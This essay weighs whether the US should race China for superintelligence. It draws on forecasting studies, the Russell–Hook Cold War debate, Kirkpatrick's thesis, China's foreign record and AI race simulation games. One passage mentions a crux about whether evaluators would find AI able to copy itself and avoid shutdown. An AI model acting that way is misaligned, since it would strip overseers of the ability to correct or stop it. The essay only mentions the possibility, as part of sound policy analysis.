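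The experts and officials would first agree on a list of outcomes in plain descriptive language, such as "no contested national election in China for 50 years after the win". The experts would then give each outcome a probability, without saying how bad it was. The officials would give each outcome a value before they saw the probabilities, so that they couldn't adjust the values to suit a decision they had already made. Anyone could then combine the probabilities and values with simple arithmetic.

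Suppose the experts disagree as Anna and Ben do, and the officials disagree as Anna and Clara do. The value of a rival's win then has four possible figures:

| | Anna's values | Clara's values |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's forecasts | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Ben's forecasts | 0.76 | 0.90 |

With the risks used earlier, racing is better if the figure is below about 0.71. If the officials adopt Clara's values, the government should hold back whichever expert is right, but if they adopt Anna's, the decision depends entirely on which expert is right.

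Experts' forecasts are never fully separate from their values. An analyst who dreads a Chinese victory may give a brutal outcome a higher probability without noticing, and officials can choose analysts whose forecasts they like. Officials also can't ask how often an analyst has been right, as a patient can ask of a doctor, because nobody has a record of predicting how governments with superintelligence behave.

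### Searching for cruxes

Once a disagreement turns out to be factual, the people involved can look for its crux, the claim that matters most. If someone changed their mind about the crux, they would also change their conclusion.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project run at the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The project looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. The 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Because the two groups disagreed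 about a probability, they could have disagreed just as strongly even if they all shared the same values.

The participants worked over eight weeks, with the median skeptic spending 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with a member of the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and proposed cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that took about an hour each. For each of these four, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened.

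The gap hardly closed, with the skeptics' median forecast rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's falling from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the policy response to AI rather than anything the skeptics said. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

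One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Most other promising questions mattered to only one group. The concerned participants wanted to know about alignment research, and the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

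The 5% figure understates how willing people were to change their minds, because the researchers weighted each change by how likely it was. In their example, someone starts with a 25% probability that AI will cause the catastrophe and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they rise to 29.7%. The researchers rate a question about such an event as only about 5 to 10% as informative as an oracle who could say whether AI would cause the catastrophe, even though one answer would change the person's view greatly.

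The groups' forecasts were closer when they were asked about a broader set of outcomes, including a collapse in population or in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the skeptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

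People who disagree about a Chinese victory may be disagreeing about how soon the winning regime would liberalize. If one expects it to take 50 years and the other 300, both might say yes when asked whether it would eventually liberalize, so a question without a date would hide their factual disagreement.

The experiment was small, and the researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so other disputes might be easier to resolve. But it shows that a purely factual disagreement can persist through two months of careful argument.

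### What evidence can settle in time

Evidence can settle a prediction about a rival's win in time to affect the decision only if the prediction meets four conditions.

Evidence can inform a decision only if it appears beforehand. Nobody can observe whether a victorious regime holds elections within 30 years until it has won and the 30 years have passed. Forecasters therefore have to rely on an earlier sign, such as how the regime uses AI before it wins, but people can also dispute whether that sign predicts the outcome.

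The prediction also needs a fair reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new one is. A reference class is fair if both sides would accept it before they knew what forecast it gave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both observations are accurate, but they suggest very different forecasts. Similarly, a forecast of whether the Chinese government would liberalize can depend on whether the forecaster looks at dictatorships that became richer or at Communist parties that still rule.

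Sometimes forecasters have no comparable past cases to work from. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die. One side has a star, three others might have one, and nobody can check. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a single number would hide how little is known. If forecasters can give only a similarly wide range for a rival's behavior, there is reason to doubt that evidence will settle the question soon.

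The signs used to judge a government's intentions should be hard to fake, because both governments know the other is watching and would benefit from looking harmless. A government can easily publish a white paper promising to share the gains from AI. Obeying a court that rules against its leader, or letting foreign inspectors into its data centers, is much harder, so these are better evidence of its intentions. They aren't conclusive, because a government that expected to dominate the world might be willing to accept a few years of inspections.

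Finally, both sides have to agree beforehand what would count as evidence. This is the main idea of adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two such studies, with 6,181 participants in all, on whether political ideology affects how readily people change their beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers preregistered both studies, recording their plans in advance.

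Suppose Beijing eased its censorship as its AI improved. Ben could say that the regime was liberalizing. Anna could say, like the Effective Altruism Forum writer, that an entrenched regime had less to fear from protest. They would need to agree in advance on a test for which they expected different results, such as whether the party would give up any power that it could not easily take back.

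## A Cold War case: Russell, Hook and Kirkpatrick on Communist rule

During the Cold War, people in the West argued about Soviet domination much as Americans now argue about a Chinese AI victory. They disagreed about how much risk of nuclear war to accept to prevent Soviet domination, and their answers depended on forecasts as well as values. Enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts.

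### The debate in The New Leader

Between April and July 1958, Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued in The New Leader, an American magazine, about what Russell later described as "whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory" (handwritten note, Russell Archives). Russell, a British philosopher, was 85 when the exchange began and was campaigning for a ban on the hydrogen bomb. Hook was an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become a firm anti-Communist. His "Foreign Policy for Survival" appeared on 7 April, and the magazine sent it to Russell three days later (Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733*, 2004). In July the magazine published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to the Russell Archives.

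Russell writes in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought Russian rule of the world would be so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to end. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that it may be "immensely better than the past" as long as people survive. On the scale used earlier, where extinction is 0 and a safe win by one's own side is 1, Hook put v below 0 and Russell put it above 0.

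Russell's reply was mostly a forecast, although the disagreement looks like one about values. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) assumed for the sake of argument that Communism was as bad as its worst enemies said. He wrote that later generations could still improve it, because past tyrannies had all eventually been "reformed or swept away." He made the same reply to Stalinists who preferred extinction to a capitalist victory.

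Suppose a Communist world is worth −0.5 while it lasts, and whatever replaces it is worth 0.9. If humanity has 1,000 years ahead of it and the tyranny lasts for 100 of them, the average value is 0.76. Extinction is the better outcome only if the tyranny lasts more than about 640 years. Two people who agreed on both values could therefore take opposite sides of the debate because one expected a much longer tyranny.

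Russell's evidence that a tyranny would be short was thin. He pointed out that Genghis Khan, a Mongol emperor he thought horrible, lived not long before Kublai Khan, one he thought admirable. He admitted that Hook could have named plenty of cases that went the other way, and that history therefore couldn't settle the question. He then argued that any chance of a better world depended on hope, and conceded that this was "not a logical argument". Hope isn't evidence that a tyranny will end, though it may be a good reason to keep working for a better world.

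Russell also had an argument that didn't depend on any forecast about Communism. In his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, he conceded that it is hard to refute someone who prefers no world to a Communist one. But he doubted that such people had a right to inflict "the death penalty" on everyone who disagreed. In 1961 he applied this argument to the people of India and Africa, who had taken no side in the quarrel and would die in the war anyway. The argument is a value judgment about consent, so a person could accept it and still agree with Hook about everything the Soviet Union would do.

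The debate also included forecasts worded as descriptions. In a similar British dispute, a letter writer in The Spectator (April 1958) called it monstrous to abandon the human enterprise over a "relatively ephemeral political quarrel". Calling the quarrel "ephemeral" makes it sound petty, but it is also a prediction that Communism will not last.

### Hook's forecasts

Hook (1962) restated his position in *The Cold War and the West*, a set of essays by several writers in the journal Partisan Review. He said the Cold War was about "human freedom", which included the freedom to say no to tyranny, and that people had often made great sacrifices to defend it. These are value judgments, but most of the rest of his case consisted of predictions.

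The first prediction was that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. If a war came anyway, Hook thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that it would destroy all life. He also argued that surrender would not bring safety, because China's Communists were unlikely to be peaceful towards Moscow once they had nuclear weapons, and the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

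He also predicted that nobody could resist a Communist government that ruled the world, and gave three reasons. People who resisted Hitler could count on countries that were still free or hostile to him. A Communist dictatorship would organize an underground movement of its own to destroy the real one. And a government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to annihilate any community that sheltered resisters unless it handed them over.

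| Premise | Held by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrannies reform or fall in time | Russell | Prediction |
| Without nuclear disarmament, nuclear war is almost certain eventually | Russell | Prediction |
| Nobody has the right to risk the lives of people who don't share their preference | Russell | Value judgment |
| A well-armed and determined West will avoid nuclear war | Hook | Prediction |
| A nuclear war would not necessarily end all life | Hook | Prediction |
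| Resistance to a Communist world government would fail | Hook | Prediction |
| Freedom is worth defending at a terrible cost | Hook | Value judgment |

The prediction about whether firmness would prevent war matters most. Suppose a free world is worth 1, a Communist world is worth v and extinction is worth 0. If staying armed carries a risk r of extinction and otherwise keeps the West free, while surrender leads safely to a Communist world, then staying armed is the better choice whenever v is below 1 − r. Hook thought r was close to 0. If he was right, even a slight preference for a free world was enough to justify staying armed, and he did not need to claim that extinction was better than Communism. Someone who put r at 0.5 would have needed to think that a Communist world was worth less than half as much as a free one.

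Neither man proposed surrender, though. Hook called the choice between war and surrender "patently absurd", since the West had so far avoided both. Russell favored steps such as a halt to nuclear tests and the removal of troops and weapons from Central Europe. Considering only war and surrender helps show how each premise affects the conclusion, but it leaves out the policies they recommended.

Hook also argued that his opponents couldn't really care about freedom. On their view, he said, nothing could justify risking a nuclear war that would destroy mankind, so it didn't matter whether the West was truly free or whether Khrushchev was milder than Stalin. He was right about people who refused to accept any risk. But someone who put r at 0.5, and valued a world under Stalin at 0.3 and one under Khrushchev at 0.7, would have stayed armed against Stalin and given way to Khrushchev.

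Russell had once taken the other side. Lackey (1984) reports in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* that Russell wrote in October 1945 that he would prefer atomic war to universal rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. He wanted to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to join a new confederation, and to go to war if it refused. He later argued that a small war while only one side had atomic bombs was less bad than a huge war once both did.

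The change in weapons between 1945 and 1958 could explain Russell's change of position without any change in his values. When an interviewer asked in 1959 whether he would have carried out the threat, he said that he would have, and that the early bombs were nowhere near as bad as the modern ones.

Russell's forecast of a short war was probably wrong even in the 1940s. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948, and had trouble getting its bombers to their targets. Lackey thinks a war would have ended with a massacre in Russia and the Red Army in control of Western Europe. Russell didn't know how few bombs there were, because the number was secret. When someone questioned his forecast in 1948, he said that "some people who knew" had told him the Soviet war effort would collapse quickly.

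### The forecasts about war

In February 1958 Russell gave humanity an even chance of still existing in 40 years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). He added that the great deterrent "will not work". The 40 years ended in 1998 without a nuclear war.

This is evidence for Hook, but it isn't very strong. Survival was certain if Hook was right and 50% likely if Russell was right, so someone who found the two forecasts equally believable in 1958 should have favored Hook's by two to one in 1998. A 50% chance of survival over 40 years means a risk of about 1.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving until 2026 was about 31%, which raises the odds in favor of Hook to a little over three to one. There is reason to be wary of even these odds, because nobody would have been left to record the opposite result.

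The absence of war doesn't show that firmness prevented it, since luck can also keep the peace for a long time. Russell pointed out in 1961 that American radar had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that bombers had taken off before anyone noticed the error. He concluded that the world was surviving by luck.

Lackey nevertheless finds a serious gap in Russell's 1959 book, which doesn't consider that nuclear weapons might make war less likely. By the late 1960s each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack, largely because it had missiles on submarines, so neither could gain much by striking first. The first nuclear-powered submarines designed to carry such missiles were already under construction when Russell was writing.

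Hook's warning about China was more accurate than most forecasts of the period. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. The fighting stayed small, but it supports his view that a world of Communist states would not automatically be peaceful.

### Kirkpatrick's thesis

Two decades later, the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick made the most influential challenge to Russell's other prediction, that tyrannies reform or fall. In *Dictatorships and Double Standards* (1979), she accused President Carter of helping to overthrow friendly dictators in Iran and Nicaragua and so bringing worse ones to power. Ronald Reagan made her ambassador to the United Nations after he read the essay.

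Kirkpatrick distinguished traditional autocracies from revolutionary ones. A traditional autocrat, such as the Shah of Iran, leaves wealth, religion, work and family life much as he found them. Revolutionary Communists "claim jurisdiction over the whole life of the society". She argued that traditional autocracies are less repressive, more likely to liberalize and better suited to American interests. She cited refugee numbers as evidence that revolutionary regimes are more repressive. By her count, more than a million people had left Cuba under Castro, one for every nine inhabitants, while about 35,000 had left each of Argentina, Brazil and Chile.

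Kirkpatrick predicted that traditional autocracies would be much more likely to democratize than Communist ones. She also made a stronger forecast, that the history of the century gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves". She noted that no Communist society had ever become a democracy, whereas Spain and Portugal were doing so and Brazil had taken its first steps.

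Even in 1979, the absence of Communist democracies was weak evidence for the strong form, because most Communist governments were only about 30 years old. Kirkpatrick herself wrote that people normally need "decades, if not centuries" to acquire the habits of democracy, and that Britain had needed seven centuries. Reformers inside the ruling parties had also begun to loosen controls in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, before Soviet troops stopped them. Those cases are better evidence about Soviet power than about whether a Communist government can change.

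She named pairs of countries, which makes the comparison unusually easy to check.

| Likelier to liberalize, according to Kirkpatrick | Less likely | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile | Cuba | Civilian presidents replaced military rule in 1983, 1985 and 1990. Cuba kept one-party rule. |
| Taiwan | China | Taiwan lifted martial law in 1987 and held a direct presidential election in 1996. China kept one-party rule. |
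| South Korea | North Korea | South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987. The Kim family still rules the North. |
| Zaire | Angola | Rebels overthrew Zaire's dictator in 1997. Angola held a multiparty election in 1992, but its civil war resumed. |

If the three South American countries count separately, Kirkpatrick was right about five of the six pairs and may have been wrong about Zaire and Angola. This is a good record, though three of the five successes depend on Cuba.

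### What happened in 1989–91

The strong form of the forecast failed within about a decade. Poland held partly free elections in June 1989, and by the end of that year Communist rule was collapsing in Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. All six countries had held competitive elections by the end of 1990. In the Soviet Union, voters could choose between rival candidates for a new congress in 1989. The Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power in 1990, and the state dissolved in December 1991.

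A defender of Kirkpatrick could fairly say that Eastern European governments such as Poland's and East Germany's did not transform themselves, because they had depended on Soviet troops and fell once the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to send any. But this doesn't explain the Soviet Union, where Gorbachev began the reforms as head of the Communist Party.

Another defense is that the Soviet Union was no longer totalitarian by the 1980s. That may be true, but a totalitarian regime that gradually becomes milder has transformed itself, and Kirkpatrick saw no grounds for expecting this. If people can relabel a regime after it changes, no event could count against the theory.

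The move to democracy was also less complete than it seemed in 1991, because Russia, Belarus and most of Central Asia returned to authoritarian rule or never left it. Predicting that Communist rule would end was therefore different from predicting that lasting democracy would follow, and in much of the former Soviet Union only the first prediction came true.

China, North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba kept one-party rule throughout. On the day Poland voted in June 1989, Chinese soldiers were killing protesters in Beijing. Every Communist government in Europe fell and most of those in Asia survived, which suggests that the European cases were closely connected. They look more like one large event centered in Moscow than nine separate pieces of evidence that Communist regimes give way. General data on how autocracies end provide more cases, but few of those autocracies tried to control a whole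 society.

### Rule without outside rivals

The Soviet regime collapsed in the events of 1989–91, 33 years after Russell and Hook's debate, without a nuclear war. That seems to favor Russell, but the two were arguing about Soviet rule of the whole world, and the regime that fell always had strong rivals.

Those rivals contributed to its fall in several ways. In the summer of 1989, East Germans escaped to West Germany through Hungary, which weakened the East German government. Soviet citizens could compare their lives with life in richer countries. The Soviet Union also spent heavily on an arms race against a larger economy. Hook had written in 1962 that the Kremlin feared outside competition, since it jammed foreign broadcasts and walled its people in. If he was right, a Communist government that ruled everywhere would have been much safer than the one that fell.

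Other causes were internal, such as shortages, officials who no longer believed in the system and Gorbachev's own choices. All of these could arise under a world government, which would also have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for censorship. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the collapse well enough to settle what would have happened without rivals.

Russell's historical examples have the same limitation. He listed Napoleon and Hitler among the conquerors ruined by the dream of ruling the world, but foreign armies defeated both. Kublai Khan is a better example for him, because the Mongol rulers grew milder while their dynasty stayed in power. But the Mongols never ruled the world either, and Kublai spent nearly two decades of his reign fighting to conquer southern China. No government has ever ruled without outside rivals, so no past case tests the prediction that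 matters most to Russell's argument.

The first of Hook's three reasons why resistance would fail therefore remains untested. The second, that a Communist dictatorship would infiltrate its opponents, has been partly tested. The East German secret police had informers throughout the opposition, including two men who led new political parties in 1990, but the regime still fell. The third concerns a monopoly of nuclear weapons, which no Communist government has ever had. However, the governments that fell in 1989 had far more force than the crowds in the streets, and most chose not to use it, so rulers who can crush resistance will not necessarily do so.

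Only the United States has ever had a nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949. Hook took comfort from how the West used it. He wrote that the West had offered to hand its monopoly over to an international organization instead of using the bomb to impose its will, and that the Soviet Union had refused. This is some evidence of how an American government behaves when it has a great advantage. But the figures Lackey cites suggest that the advantage was smaller than it looked. A country with thirteen bombs and unreliable bombers could not have dictated terms to the world, so its restraint in 1947 is a poor guide to what it would do with an overwhelming lead.

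## Whether winning would give one state power over the others

People who fear a rival's AI victory predict that the winner could rule other countries or give them orders, and that it would. Someone who thinks a Chinese winner has a 50% chance of being able to dominate other states, and a 40% chance of trying if it could, should put the chance of domination at 20%. Halving either number halves the result, so evidence about both ability and intention matters.

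### How much power is enough

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, who wrote the post for the research group Convergence Analysis, sets out four claims behind the case for racing:

- People could build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- The United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
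- Racing is the best way to make American values prevail, even after rivals react.

Advocates usually argue about the last claim and assume the others. Mateusz mainly disputes that the advantage is attainable soon, and the objections apply at least as strongly to China, which is behind.

One objection is that a much stronger state often still fails to control a weaker one. The United States had far more money and firepower than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller than the gap in any of those wars.

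These wars are better evidence about governing a country than about defeating one. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks, and their worst troubles came during the occupation. The United States also faced limits that the winner of an AI race might escape. More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and voters turned against the war, but a state with robot soldiers would mostly lose machines. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and the Taliban had refuges in Pakistan. If one state dominated all the others, its enemies would have no foreign state to arm or shelter them.

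Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have kept outsiders away. The example is weak evidence, as the post partly admits, because nobody has much to gain by conquering the island.

Mateusz counts an advantage as decisive only if it lets the United States impose its values "with acceptable moral costs" and keep its influence in the long run. That standard suits an American who wants to spread democracy without committing atrocities, but it is too demanding for judging the danger from a rival. A ruthless government would accept doing more harm, and it might want obedience on only a few issues. Someone could therefore agree that the United States would gain little from a lead and still fear a Chinese lead.

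Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to dominating a great power. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might overcome them, by locating submarines and mobile launchers before a first strike or by building an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that defenders could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Rendall and colleagues suspect that people are as poorly placed to guess at this as gorillas are to guess how humans might defeat them.

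An attacker would need to be almost certain of disarming a nuclear-armed rival. An American missile submarine carries around 90 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine could lose its largest cities. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A winner might be able to dictate to Vietnam even if it couldn't disarm the United States, so the fear is better founded for weak states than for the Americans who most often express it.

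### How a lead of months could become decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would bring dominance. They suggest that if AI advances through numbered levels, a state might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15 to dominate them. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons, and robotics is improving too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.

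The usual reply is that AI could speed up AI research, so that each generation builds the next one faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that in such an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also raises the possibility that a small American lead would compound into a much larger one.

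The best models have steadily gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lead is about eight points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leader's AI then makes research ten times faster, and the follower's AI does the same seven months later, the leader gains 82 points in those seven months, nearly six years of progress at the old rate. The follower is still seven months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. It is hard to think of a great power that has fallen so far behind another so quickly.

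Many specialists take a speedup of this size seriously, though nobody has experienced one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Theft could remove most of the advantage. If the follower copied each of the leader's models a month after it appeared, and had enough chips to run them, the gap in the example would be about 12 points instead of 82. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the top level would stop the most capable states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A follower could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

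The lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Building thousands of missile interceptors would take more than seven months unless AI sped up factories as well as research. Cyberattacks need no factories, but Mateusz doubts that AI would make them decisive. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took years to prepare and required detailed intelligence about its target. Mateusz thinks gathering such intelligence is harder to automate than writing code. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview have since become much better at finding software flaws, which makes the coding easier but doesn't supply intelligence about the target.

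### How long leads have lasted

So far, American companies have kept their lead without widening it much. Other testers find gaps similar to Epoch AI's seven-month average but disagree about the trend. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that it has stayed roughly constant on an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between the best closed models and Chinese models that anyone can download is shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that gap was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and between four and seven months in 2026.

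Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese AI "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). But a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

Rankings can also change within weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ahmed reports that by late November the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, although the company had changed its method in the meantime.

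Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) remarks that American companies have a "commanding resource lead" but can't seem to pull away. This is good evidence that a follower can keep up under present conditions, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research, because the steady 14 points a year that Epoch reports does not suggest that such a period has begun. China would also have to overtake the United States before it could open a decisive lead.

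### China's record

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery finds three fears in American statements about the race: that China will overthrow Western governments, that it will become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, and that it will become too strong for the United States to overthrow its government. Panickssery thinks most of the statements suggest the first fear, and that this fear is unfounded.

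Most of the following comparisons come from Panickssery, but the examples of coups and the American nuclear policy are additions.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military bases | One, in Djibouti | More than 700 |
| Defense treaties | One, with North Korea | NATO, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines |
| Military spending | 1.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Covert coups abroad | Almost none | Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, among others |
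| First use of nuclear weapons | Promises never to do it | Makes no such promise |

Panickssery also quotes Henry Kissinger, who called American exceptionalism "missionary" and wrote that China "does not proselytize". On this view, the Chinese government thinks its culture is superior but doesn't feel obliged to spread its institutions.

Panickssery overstates the case by claiming that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border and never tried to topple a foreign government covertly. A Ming dynasty fleet captured a Sri Lankan king in about 1411, and under Mao China supported Communist rebels in Burma, Malaya and Thailand. Attacking only neighbors isn't very reassuring either, because China has 14 of them on land. It fought India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979.

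The article doesn't discuss Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people that Beijing claims. A 2005 Chinese law authorizes "non-peaceful means" to prevent its secession, and Chinese forces have held several large exercises around it since 2022. Beijing is clearly willing to threaten people who don't want its rule. But it sees taking Taiwan as finishing a civil war, so its claim is poor evidence of what it would do to Japan or France.

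The South China Sea is a better test, because other countries claim the same islands and waters. China took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988. It has since built airstrips on artificial islands. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea, and China rejected the ruling. Its coast guard has fired water cannon at Philippine boats. China evidently uses force to win disputed territory from weaker states, though it hasn't tried to choose their governments.

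China also punishes governments for political acts. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. It blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there under its own name in 2021. These cases are probably the best evidence that a dominant China would give orders to distant countries, at least about Taiwan and criticism of the Communist Party.

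Exports of surveillance technology are harder to interpret. Chinese companies such as Huawei have sold cameras and data systems to police in dozens of countries, including Ecuador and Serbia. These systems can help a government watch its opponents and may give Beijing influence or data. But the buyers chose them, and American companies sell such technology abroad too.

### Power and ambition

Panickssery offers a counterexample to the article's own argument. In 1895 a European might have dismissed American industrialization because the United States had a tiny army and had barely expanded beyond its own continent. Three years later it took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain and annexed Hawaii. It then fought a long war against Filipinos who wanted independence, and it occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934. If countries become aggressive when they become powerful, China's past restraint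 may reflect only its past weakness.

A reader of the article made a stronger claim, writing that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily and with almost no harm to itself, "obviously they would do so." If this is true because of how states in general behave, it also applies to the United States.

The American record since 1945 is mixed. Besides supporting coups, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the UN Security Council's authorization, and its chip controls restrict what foreign companies may sell to China. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an ally. But the United States gave the Philippines independence in 1946 and handed power back to elected governments in Japan and West Germany. Its allies can also refuse its demands, as the Philippines did in 1991, when its Senate voted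 to end the lease on a large American naval base and the Americans left.

Mateusz adds that the United States didn't try to stop weaker enemies from catching up by attacking Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s. The post treats this as evidence that Americans wouldn't use a lead in AI aggressively, which would make racing for one pointless. But the Soviet Union could have retaliated against Western Europe, and North Korea against Seoul, so fear of retaliation may explain the restraint just as well as moral scruples do.

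Other governments have reason to wonder whether the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, a possibility that *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling." The paper warns that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about powerful AI.

Someone who believes that all states abuse overwhelming power should fear either country winning. To fear a Chinese win much more, they need a reason to think China would behave worse than the United States with the same power. The two countries' records abroad don't clearly show that it would, so the reason would have to come from how they are governed at home, such as whether courts and elections would still restrain an American president who had superintelligence.

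### What happened in the simulation games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three main facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

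Often several teams reached the AI on the last turn, so there was no single winner. Teams regularly stole models or research secrets from one another. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories.

The facilitators think a runner-up feels justified in attacking because it sees the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. The belief that the winner will dominate everyone could therefore cause a war even if it is false. They recommend an agreement in which democratic and non-democratic states promise to leave each other's systems of government alone.

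Over the years, they became more willing to accept a Chinese win, especially under such an agreement, although they describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They wrote that losing the race while keeping Western autonomy and values would be "still a far better outcome than global or existential catastrophe". In the terms used earlier, they put v well above 0 if Western states keep their autonomy, but not necessarily above 0.71, the break-even point in the earlier example. The disputed prediction is whether Western states would keep their autonomy, because a victorious China could break its promise. The facilitators say preventing this would require technical safeguards inside the AI and checks on each side's most secret projects, which is more cooperation than states have ever managed.

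The games are weak evidence about how much power AI would bring, because the designers set that in the rules. They are also weak evidence about Chinese intentions, because most players were young, educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the report, acknowledge that their conclusions are subjective.

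### Which parts evidence could settle

Some evidence about AI's abilities could appear before the decisions are made. Anyone can watch whether the best models start to gain more than 14 points a year, and whether the follower falls further behind in points. But the warning might be short, and nobody will know whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent until a state tries it. Companies can also easily distort public scores by keeping their best models secret or choosing flattering tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the time, but it performed closer to the older GPT-5 in CAISI's private tests. People disagree about which past cases to compare AI with. Skeptics point to technologies such as electricity, which rivals adopted over decades, while people who expect an intelligence explosion could point to the European conquest of the Americas.

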